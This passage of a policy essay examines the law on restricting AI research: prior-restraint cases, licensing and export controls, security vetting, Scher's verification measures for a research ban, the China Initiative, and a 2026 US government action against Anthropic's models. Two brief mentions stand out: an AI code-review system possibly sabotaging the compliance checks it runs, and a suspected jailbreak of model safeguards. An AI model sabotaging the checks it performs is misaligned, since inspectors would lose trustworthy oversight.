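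The policy has lasted. COGR, an association of research universities, noted in 2001 that nobody had revoked it, and FAS (2010) reported that the Defense Department had reaffirmed it. But it covers only federally funded research and excludes the proprietary work that frontier developers do. It also lets agencies review existing grants for possible classification, and any statute that provides otherwise overrides it. A president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

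### When a court may forbid publication

An order that forbids speech before it takes place is a prior restraint. American judges distrust prior restraints more than punishment afterwards, because punishment at least lets the public hear the speech first. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the state had used a nuisance law to shut down a Minneapolis newspaper that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. But Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed a few exceptions. He wrote that in wartime a government might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships.

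Forty years later, the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg had leaked. The government asked the courts to stop publication. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) the Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three, but the justices in the majority gave different reasons. Potter Stewart would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Lawyers now usually treat this as the Court's test, although only Byron White joined Stewart's opinion. White also thought it important that Congress had not authorised such a ban.

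Congress had authorised injunctions to protect nuclear secrets. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine with a circulation of about 40,000, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its reporter, Howard Morland, had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had never seen a classified nuclear document. He had pieced the design together over six months from public sources, visits and interviews. A professor who saw a draft sent it to the Department of Energy, which sought an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act, relying also on the born-secret rule.

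In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He explained that a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*), while a mistake against it would infringe precious rights. The government had argued that the article would substantially increase the risk that other countries would obtain a bomb, or obtain one sooner, but had not claimed that anyone would build one at once. Warren nevertheless found that the harm met Stewart's test.

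Warren reached this conclusion without letting either side cross-examine the other's experts, and he rejected a proposal for an independent panel. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances, but they could not tell their clients what they learned. The defence found a weapons designer, Ray Kidder, who could dispute the government's evidence. Another government scientist testified that any competent physicist could work out the same facts from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Then a researcher found a report with detailed bomb designs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Warren ruled that officials had declassified it by mistake, so it did not count as public.

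The magazine appealed, which might have produced a ruling on whether the born-secret rule was constitutional. But on 16 September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter in which a computer programmer set out his own design. The government dropped its case as moot because the information was already public. The decision of the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 1 October, consists of the word "dismissed". Morland's article appeared in November. No higher court has decided whether Warren was right, and his ruling does not bind other judges.

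In the 1990s, courts heard a case closer to the circumstances of AI research. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The State Department treated encryption software as a weapon and told him he needed an export licence. A district court ruled that the code was speech and the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed, two to one, because cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas and because the scheme set no firm time limit and allowed no review in court. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did, and this case too ended without a binding decision.

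### How a law on AI research would fare

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these precedents to two possible laws, one classifying AI research and one licensing the release of models. Aaron Scher also co-wrote the draft treaty to halt work on superintelligent AI. He and Alex Mark think both laws would be sound policy, but they openly discuss how such laws might fail. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls the analysis a starting point.

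Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, but probably not model weights. They argue that people write algorithms in a language other people can read, and also discuss and teach them. Weights give instructions to a machine, and nobody debates them one by one. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may express something while its lift shafts and foundations do not.

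They liken weights to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, and write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in Bernstein's case. The panel left that question open, because Bernstein wanted to publish source code. Their conclusion may still be right, but no court has drawn the analogy it rests on.

If research is speech, a classification scheme becomes a prior restraint when the government uses it to stop publication. Marking a paper secret would not be enough to justify this, just as it was not enough for the Pentagon Papers. The government would have to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and Mark and Scher think it would need hard evidence to do so. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, whereas everyone knew what a nuclear bomb could do. They add that courts might give a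 company's research less protection than a university's, but a law would have to cover both.

A law that licensed the release of models would probably have an easier time. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts have required of licensing schemes, largely since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship:

1. clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
2. a prompt decision;
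3. review by a court;
4. a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The Invention Secrecy Act would do badly against this list. A secrecy order requires only an agency's opinion that disclosure would harm national security, and it can be appealed only to a member of the president's cabinet. Congress should not copy the Act if it wants an AI licensing law to survive.

The legal standard would also depend on what the licence tested. If officials asked only whether a model could break into computers, a judge might treat the rule as neutral about what people say, and the government would then need to show only that the rule substantially served an important interest. If officials screened for particular text, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, the government would need to show that the rule was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could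 meet even that standard. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid a charity from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, even without proof that an attack was imminent. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the Court was discussing help given to particular groups and left independent advocacy free, and someone who posts a model for anyone to use is not obviously working with such a group.

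Finally, Congress would have to legislate. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers. Mark and Scher think no existing statute clearly lets an agency classify AI research or block the release of a model. They consider the Defense Production Act, which an earlier presidential order on AI used, a poor substitute because Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to restrict them.

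Even with a statute, the usual procedure for writing rules may be too slow. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, public comment takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final version can take 90 more. These steps could take 210 to 240 days in total, not counting drafting time. Closed models' lead over open ones is usually shorter than that, so a rule that listed particular secret methods could be out of date when it took effect. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, and existing exceptions for military matters and emergencies might apply. But a faster procedure would give the scientists bound by the rule less chance to object to it.

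### Disagreement about what counts as speech

Some lawyers would extend free speech protection to much more than algorithms. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI firms make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and shape its guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices of which posts to display as a kind of editing. He also argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, likewise argue that Anthropic's design choices for its models are protected expression.

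If they are right, Mark and Scher's reason for leaving weights unprotected looks too simple. A ban on gramophone records would restrict music, even though nobody can read the grooves. Researchers who exchange weights to check results could also argue, as Bernstein did about source code, that this is how their field communicates. The argument is weaker for an ordinary commercial model, which customers mostly use as a tool.

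Others would protect less speech. The law professor Peter Salib, whose work Mark and Scher cite, argues that an AI model's outputs are not protected speech at all, because no person is using them to say anything. Robert Bork went much further in 1971, arguing that the First Amendment protects only political speech, which would exclude scientific papers. The Supreme Court has not accepted a view that narrow. But when *The Progressive* appealed, the government argued that the First Amendment did not protect "technical data", and the case ended before the judges could rule on that argument.

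The government can sometimes restrict something even if it counts as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expressive, but upheld an order against posting it online because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Other courts have since upheld limits on code for similar reasons. A government that wanted to suppress an AI method would therefore have a stronger legal case for restricting the code than the paper describing it. Restricting only the code would inconvenience honest scientists, but a skilled rival could often recreate it from the paper.

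### A training method that halves costs

Suppose five researchers at an American university discover a way to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. They want to publish a paper, the code and the weights of a small model they trained as a test. A defence official asks them not to, and they refuse.

Existing law gives the official few ways to stop publication. The method has nothing to do with atomic weapons, so the secrecy rules for them don't apply. If the team has a federal grant, the funding agency could review the work for classification under NSDD-189, but it could not if a private foundation is paying. If the university's lawyers apply for a patent before the paper appears, a secrecy order could stop publication without involving a judge. The team can avoid that risk by not seeking a patent.

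Suppose Congress declares that any method that cuts training costs by more than a quarter is born secret, and lets the government seek an injunction. Scher's draft treaty assumes that the computing needed for training falls threefold each year. At that rate, a method that halves it is worth log 2 ÷ log 3, or about 0.63, of a year's progress. The damage from publishing the paper would therefore be to let a rival act roughly seven and a half months sooner than it otherwise might. The gain would be smaller if the rival was about to find the method anyway.

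The team should win under Stewart's test, which required the government to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The damage would be indirect, because a rival would have to use the method to train a dangerous model and somebody would then have to misuse that model. These steps would take months, so the damage would not be immediate either. It might well be irreparable, because nobody can recall a published paper and a powerful model could do permanent harm, but Stewart required all three.

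Under Warren's reasoning, a court might block the paper. He weighed the harms of two possible mistakes, which amounts to allowing a ban whenever *pL* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the added chance of a disaster, *L* the loss if it happens and *C* the harm done by censorship. If publication adds one chance in 100,000 of a disaster that would kill ten million people, the expected loss is 100 lives, and many judges would find it hard to allow publication. But the same calculation would justify suppressing a great deal of ordinary research, because a large enough *L* can justify a ban even when *p* is tiny. Stewart's requirement that publication would "surely" cause harm prevents this, but it would occasionally allow something terrible to be published.

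The capabilities that models showed in 2026 strengthen the government's case, though mainly against other kinds of publication. When Mark and Scher wrote, a judge might have dismissed the danger as speculation. Government lawyers can now cite Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that a model can attack computers. If a paper explained how to make a model break into particular power stations before their operators had fixed the security flaws, a court could reasonably find direct and immediate harm. Such a paper would resemble the sailing dates of troopships, because an enemy could use it at once and it would soon become harmless.

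The university team's method is different because it makes every model cheaper to train, including models for medicine and for defending computers. Evidence that some AI models are dangerous does not show that this paper would surely lead to an attack. The events of 2026 also help the team in one respect, because Zhipu AI's open model has similar abilities. The more such models anyone can download, the less harm a court can attribute to one more paper.

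Even with a weak case, the government might get most of what it wants through delay. Warren's first order came on 9 March 1979, and *The Progressive* remained under a ban until September. Six months matters more in AI than it did in nuclear weapons research, and the team could win on appeal after its result had lost much of its value to other scientists. A law that properly protected free speech would require a full hearing within a few weeks, with independent experts who could test the government's claims, and would let the ban lapse if the court missed the deadline.

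The government would also risk confirming the secret by suing. During the *Progressive* case, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's statements had confirmed Morland's design was largely correct, which nobody could have learned from public sources. Rivals would learn from a lawsuit over the training method that this idea, out of the hundreds that researchers publish, probably works at full scale. Officials might sometimes keep the secret better by not drawing attention to the paper.

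### The same paper in Britain and Europe

European judges would weigh the case differently. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society, including for national security. Unlike American law, it does not presume that a ban in advance is unlawful, although the European Court of Human Rights examines such bans with particular care. British courts stopped newspapers from reporting the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former officer of the security service MI5. The European Court held in 1991 that the ban was justified at first but not after the book, *Spycatcher*, had appeared in the United States. By the same reasoning, an order against the university team would become much harder to defend once another laboratory had published the method.

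Britain has no born-secret rule for AI. The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly binds officials, government contractors and people who receive leaked information, and would not cover an independent discovery. British officials can keep a patent application secret, as American ones can. They could also try export controls, but the Export Control Act 2002 forbids them to interfere with ordinary scientific communication more than necessary.

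The Dutch government did use export law against a scientific paper in 2012, when it told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed a licence to publish his work on how H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed it, because the exemption for basic scientific research did not cover his work. An appeal court set that judgment aside two years later on procedural grounds, so the question remains unsettled in the Netherlands too. A government that wanted to use export law to stop the university team would first have to add AI training methods to its list of controlled technologies, and scientists could at least read that list to see what was forbidden.

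## Monitoring the people who do the research

Export law restricts who researchers may talk to as well as what they may publish. If a government put a training method on its list of controlled technologies, explaining it to a colleague in the same office could count as exporting it, depending on the colleague's nationality. A lockdown therefore requires officials to decide who may do the research and to monitor those researchers afterwards. The United States already does this with nuclear weapons designers and the staff of defence contractors, and their experience gives some idea of what AI researchers could expect.

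### Life with a clearance

A security clearance is an official finding that the government can trust someone with secrets. Applicants list their past addresses, jobs, relatives, debts and foreign contacts, investigators check the answers, and an official then decides. In 2026 contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers. Just over half of the 243 days passed after investigators had finished, while applicants waited for a decision. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the government's Performance Accountability Council, gives only 60 days for high-risk cases, but that figure covers only the investigation and excludes the slowest tenth of cases.

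Closed models lead the best open one by about four months, so a researcher hired to develop a new method might get her clearance after rivals had caught up. Agencies can let people start work before a final decision, after a preliminary check. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of the people going through vetting do not have to wait for that decision, though this figure includes people whose jobs involve no secrets. Clearing 30,000 AI researchers at once would add about a fifth to the 152,000 investigations already pending.

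Agencies used to reinvestigate cleared staff every five years or so, but now check official records continuously and follow up on anything worrying. The system covers about 984,000 contractor staff. ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new project, and that employers have no reliable timetable for resolving one.

The most sensitive work takes place in secure rooms. Staff leave their phones outside, and security officers can log what they do on their computers. People with access to such secrets must report foreign trips in advance and disclose continuing contact with foreigners. Intelligence staff also agree that, for the rest of their lives, they will submit what they write about their work for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted,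 even though the government accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed no classified information.

Lifelong review would probably burden AI researchers more than spies, because a retired spy can write about something else. A researcher who leaves a secret project for a hospital will still write about training methods, and a reviewer will have to judge whether each paper draws on what she learned on the project. The government might prefer to restrict where she can work next. But California, where many frontier developers have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so Congress would have to override that rule.

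### Vetting by nationality

Under the deemed export rule, a conversation between colleagues can count as an export to the country where the foreign colleague most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence. The employer needs a licence if sending the technology to that country would require one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* justify the rule on the ground that working side by side is the most effective way to pass on technical know-how.

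Each export licence application covers one person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) call for the person's passport, visa, education, jobs, publications and military service, with an explanation of any gaps. An employer that gets a licence must report each year on the person's immigration and employment status. If the person has left, the employer must also report why and whether the new job is abroad, if it knows.

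The rule does not apply to American citizens, permanent residents or refugees, and it would have been little use against the spies at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs was born in Germany but became a British subject in 1942, so the rule would have treated him as British. Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, who also spied there, were born in the United States.

Normally only American citizens can hold a security clearance. A Chinese-born researcher with a green card can work on export-controlled technology without a licence, but she would probably have to leave the project if the government classified it.

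Many people could be in her position. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The share born abroad may be lower, since the estimate also counts Americans who studied overseas, and some immigrants will have become citizens. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Caught in the Crossfire* that Chinese students earned 17 per cent of American doctorates across science and engineering in 2020. About 87 per cent of Chinese graduates have stayed in the United States.

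In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to briefly bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. An essay for the Harvard Law Review called this a considerable stretch of the law. Just Security recommends vetting people according to their access and conduct instead. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and business ties. The few who could copy the model weights would undergo something close to a security clearance investigation.

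This is fairer than a ban on foreigners, but it can make decisions hard to appeal. California law lets job applicants request a copy of a background report that an outside firm prepares on them, but some security specialists object that a counterintelligence assessment should stay secret. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation. An engineer who lost her access would then have little idea what to dispute. The government would need to give her at least a summary and let an independent reviewer read the rest.

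Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme vets many foreign postgraduates and researchers, who must get a certificate before working on sensitive subjects. Citizens of the European Union, the United States and several other allies are exempt.

### Twenty-eight ways to check a ban

Secrecy lets approved people do the research and keeps the results from everyone else, while a ban tries to stop anyone from doing it. Secure rooms, monitored computers and review before publication can serve either aim, but foreign inspectors fit much better with a ban. A government that hides a training method from its rivals will not want them reading its laboratories' code, whereas countries that have agreed to a halt may insist on inspection.

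Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 measures, in four groups, for checking compliance with a treaty banning such research. Eight, including whistleblowing and search warrants, are for finding secret projects. Twelve apply to organisations and researchers who declare themselves to inspectors because their skills or lawful work come close to what the treaty forbids. Five are for checking how known AI chips are used. The last three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading, though Scher admits that these are not verification in the usual sense.

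Scher proposes placing full-time auditors inside selected companies, modeled on the resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The auditors would observe daily operations, as the inspectors do, and look for prohibited research. Like the inspectors, they would be independent of the company, because they would work for the verification authority. But they would intrude more on privacy, because a reactor inspector mostly checks equipment and procedures, while an AI auditor would have to follow what researchers were thinking of trying.

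Automated code review would leave less for people to read. An AI system would examine all the code that a declared organisation's staff wrote, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents too. It would tell inspectors only about possible violations, such as code for a new training algorithm, and not about the company's other secrets. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws, and can overrule them when they are wrong. But a mistaken report to inspectors could start a criminal investigation. Scher also says inspectors would need proof that the review took place every time, and that the AI system was competent and was not sabotaging the checks.

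Researchers would also have to register their plans before starting work. Scher cites clinical trials and the university boards that approve research on human subjects as precedents. He thinks registration would mainly prevent accidental violations and would leave deliberate violators with fewer excuses. However, the boards are a poor precedent, because under American rules they are not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Reviewers of AI plans would have to judge those effects, which Scher concedes are hard to predict.

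Monitoring chips means watching their owners and users. Inspectors could record how much power a chip draws, how heavily it uses its memory and which organisation is using it, and software would estimate whether the work was a prohibited experiment. Cloud companies offer tools of this kind to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. This information reveals little about anyone's ideas. A separate measure on Scher's list, scanning the content of requests to AI models and of their answers, would reveal far more. It would cover the ordinary customers of any monitored data centre, including patients asking about an illness and journalists working on a story.

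Finally, inspectors could interview researchers and officials about whether prohibited work had continued after the ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's country of origin might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That might reassure an American questioned by foreign inspectors, but it could frighten someone who had fled that country's government. And since the research would be a crime, an American could refuse to answer under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves.

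### Privacy, warrants and academic freedom

A private company can generally read what its employees write on its computers, and many do. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so it could apply if officials required the monitoring and used the results. Scher acknowledges that it would be new for outside inspectors to oversee monitoring software. European law also protects employees' privacy from their employers. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an engineer whose employer read his private messages, partly because its courts had not checked whether the company had warned him how far the monitoring went.

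Homes and personal computers have stronger protection. An American judge ordinarily issues a search warrant only on probable cause, meaning specific grounds to expect evidence of a crime in that place, and a doctorate in machine learning would not meet that standard. Scher proposes international warrants, perhaps approved by a judge the host country has accepted. He also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which countries have no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, although no country has yet demanded one. The American law that carries out the convention still requires a warrant when a site's owner objects. An AI treaty could do the same, though inspections would be slower.

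Scher also includes polygraph tests, though he notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. He argues that even a weak signal could justify a closer look. But with few violators among thousands of researchers, most people given a closer look after failing an unreliable test would be innocent.

Registration also raises an academic freedom objection, because it restricts a scientist before she has anything to publish. Under the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, scientific research shall be free of constraint, though governments may limit that right by law when necessary and proportionate. The US Supreme Court has called academic freedom a special concern of the First Amendment, but has never clearly said how far it protects an individual's choice of experiment. A registration scheme that covered only a short public list of methods would be much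 easier to defend than one that required every machine-learning department to seek approval for its plans.

### The China Initiative

The United States recently placed a group of scientists under suspicion. The Justice Department began the China Initiative in 2018 to combat Chinese economic espionage. According to Xie and colleagues, it mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions, especially on grant applications, and brought criminal charges against about two dozen of them. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) reports that *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases of all kinds. The magazine found in December 2021 that nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage and that about a quarter had been convicted.

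Some of the academic cases failed. Police arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, on four counts. A judge threw out three of those convictions in September 2022, as Robitzski reported in *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative*, and an appeal court reversed the fourth in 2024. But a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese origin, of lying about his paid work for a Chinese university and of tax offences.

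Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of national security cases, ended the programme in February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, the speech announcing his decision, he said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He said the department would look more closely at whether an academic had intended to deceive and whether the case involved national or economic security.

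Some evidence suggests unequal treatment beyond the Initiative. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a study of cases under the Economic Espionage Act, found that people of Chinese heritage made up 52 per cent of defendants after 2009. Those convicted received an average of 25 months in prison, compared with 11 for defendants with Western names. These averages don't prove bias by themselves, because the offences may have differed in seriousness.

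Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as researchers, 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 per cent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of those avoiding grants feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. The sample was not random, and Xie and colleagues warn that it probably exaggerates the harm, although two similar surveys gave consistent results.

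Studies of what scientists did also found harm. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,926 American-based scientists who had written papers with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors were from other countries. After 2019 the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal money a year and were more likely to stop publishing. Many moved to new topics, which reduced the loss for some but did not significantly protect scientists of Asian descent. The study does not show how much of the loss came from rejected applications and how much from scientists who had stopped applying.

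Flynn and colleagues found that the output of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8 to 11 per cent, and that ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. They date the change from about 2016, two years before the China Initiative began, and attribute it mainly to a sense of hostility rather than to any one policy. The effects also reached ethnically Chinese scientists from other countries and people who were probably Chinese Americans. The Initiative can't be responsible for all of this, though it may well have made matters worse. A research brief from Stanford's SCCEI reports that departures of China-born scientists, which were already rising, increased by 75 per cent after the programme began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China.

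This is unjust, and it also weakens the security a lockdown is meant to provide. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who ran an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, moved back to China and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. Nobody can say how much the Initiative influenced him, but a policy that drives away even a few researchers like him may give a rival more than it protects.

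Pressure on researchers with Chinese ties continued after the Justice Department's China Initiative ended in 2022. WilmerHale's *DOJ Revives China Initiative Tactics* (2025) describes how the department now uses the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to pursue universities over these ties. In January 2026 Congress dropped a proposal to bring back the Initiative, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026), after a campaign in which the Forum took part.

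### Would a small number of people be enough?

Supporters of monitoring can reply that a well-designed scheme would affect few people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts the number of researchers who matter at thousands or tens of thousands, because the skills needed to advance the frontier are rare. That is a small fraction of the number of contractor staff whose records the American government already checks continuously. Scher also expects AI systems to do more of the research, and argues that closely monitoring machines raises fewer legal and moral objections.

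The estimated number of people to monitor ranges from a few thousand, if inspectors count only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, if they include every software engineer and everyone who works at an AI chip company. Monitoring machines can also involve monitoring people, because checking what an AI model is working on can mean reading what its users asked.

Monitoring a few researchers also affects others. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academics under the China Initiative, but hundreds of scientists in a survey by Xie and colleagues said they no longer felt safe. People who share a suspect's surname or field may change their work to avoid attention, and a government can't easily reassure them.

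Automated checks would give real but limited protection. Suppose 30,000 researchers each submit ten pieces of code a day for 250 days a year, and the reviewing system wrongly flags one harmless piece in 10,000. Each year it would examine 75 million pieces and raise about 7,500 false alarms, or 30 every working day. If there were 100 real violations and the system caught 90, about 99 per cent of the pieces it flagged would still be harmless. Most researchers would keep their privacy in a given year, but someone would read the code of thousands who had done nothing wrong. Researchers with the most unusual ideas would probably be flagged most often, because the system would be looking for new methods.

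Inspectors could reduce the harm by having a second system check each alarm, hiding the researcher's name until a person had confirmed the problem, and publishing error rates by nationality. They would also have to tell people when an alarm had led someone to read their work. Scher believes that making the research illegal would by itself cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If he is roughly right, most of the people monitored daily would already have decided to obey, which is a reason to begin with the least intrusive measures.

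A government could misuse even an accurate monitoring system. Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, officials could use some of his measures for political repression, suppression of legitimate research or excessive surveillance. He considers whistleblowing channels fairly safe from such misuse and says that other measures would have to be implemented extremely carefully, but he leaves the design of the safeguards to later work. Officials with software that searches every laboratory document for a forbidden algorithm could also use it to find a draft letter to a newspaper, and the researchers might never learn that someone had changed the search.

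## The confidential US review of AI models in 2026

Researchers under that kind of monitoring would depend on officials whose rules they could not fully see. American AI developers had some experience of this in 2026, when the government began reviewing their most capable models under rules it did not publish. The review covered the release of finished products. The government classified no research and left developers free to publish their methods, so the review is only indirect evidence about a lockdown. But it is a good recent example of how officials act when they control powerful AI in the name of national security and can decide how much to reveal.

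### An order that disclaimed licensing

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not specify the threshold because it was to be set in the same classified process.

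The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and, if it was, give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company received it. The company and the government would then choose "trusted partners", organisations that would get the model early so that they could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order sets no limit on how long the partners could have the model before its general release.

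The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a compulsory licence or any other required permission to develop or release a model, so developers could decline to take part. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review would have gaps if major developers declined, if the criteria were too narrow, or if 30 days were too short to find the dangers. It also said a government store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

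In Pozen's terms the benchmark was a shallow secret, because the public order disclosed that it existed and who was in charge of it. The choice of the NSA is harder to defend. The agency protects government networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may want to use the models it is judging. Three days after the order, the president issued a second document telling security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. That is a legitimate aim, but a tester with no use for the models would have fewer reasons to keep a model to itself.

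### The June order against Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a later lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

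Anthropic told the public about the letter. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that the company had received no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards, but it had to work out for itself what to fix.

On 26 June the government let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic and the administration had agreed on guardrails, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. Most customers had been without access for 18 days. CEPA, a research organisation that studies Europe and the United States, argued that the shutdown hurt people who were using the models to defend computers and angered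 Europeans.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party two days before the letter. Amodei wanted the tests to cover cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and the automation of research. Such a law would have given Anthropic published rules and an identifiable tester. Instead the government, which had disclaimed licensing ten days earlier, used what Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

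That instrument was export control law, which the department had never used to control access to an AI model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The essay for the Harvard Law Review is more doubtful. Export rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, and a customer who types a question into a website never receives the model's weights. The government could reply that a foreigner might distil the model from its answers. But someone with a program's object code can also extract its secrets with enough work, and the rules do not treat that possibility as a release. According to the essay, there is no good reason to treat distillation differently.

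Rozenshtein also suggested that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop something the rules already cover. On that theory, the department could perhaps have stopped Anthropic's models from answering foreigners' questions about missile guidance. But its letter required a licence for the two models themselves and did not identify any controlled item they would help to develop.

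Legion LegalTech sued the government on 23 June, but once the department lifted the controls, a judge had much less to decide. The government avoided a ruling in a similar way in 1979, when it dropped its case against *The Progressive*. Without a ruling, the department can use the same legal theory again, and the next developer will not know whether it is lawful.

In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to partners that the government had vetted. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI did this at the government's request and without any public order. Although the arrangement was formally voluntary, few companies would have felt free to refuse, because officials had just shut down a competitor's best models in an evening and the framework that would have set limits on such requests did not yet exist.

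### A framework for those invited

Officials finished the framework around 1 August. Two days later, an unnamed White House official confirmed to reporters that it was finished but declined to describe it. The official said that some things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

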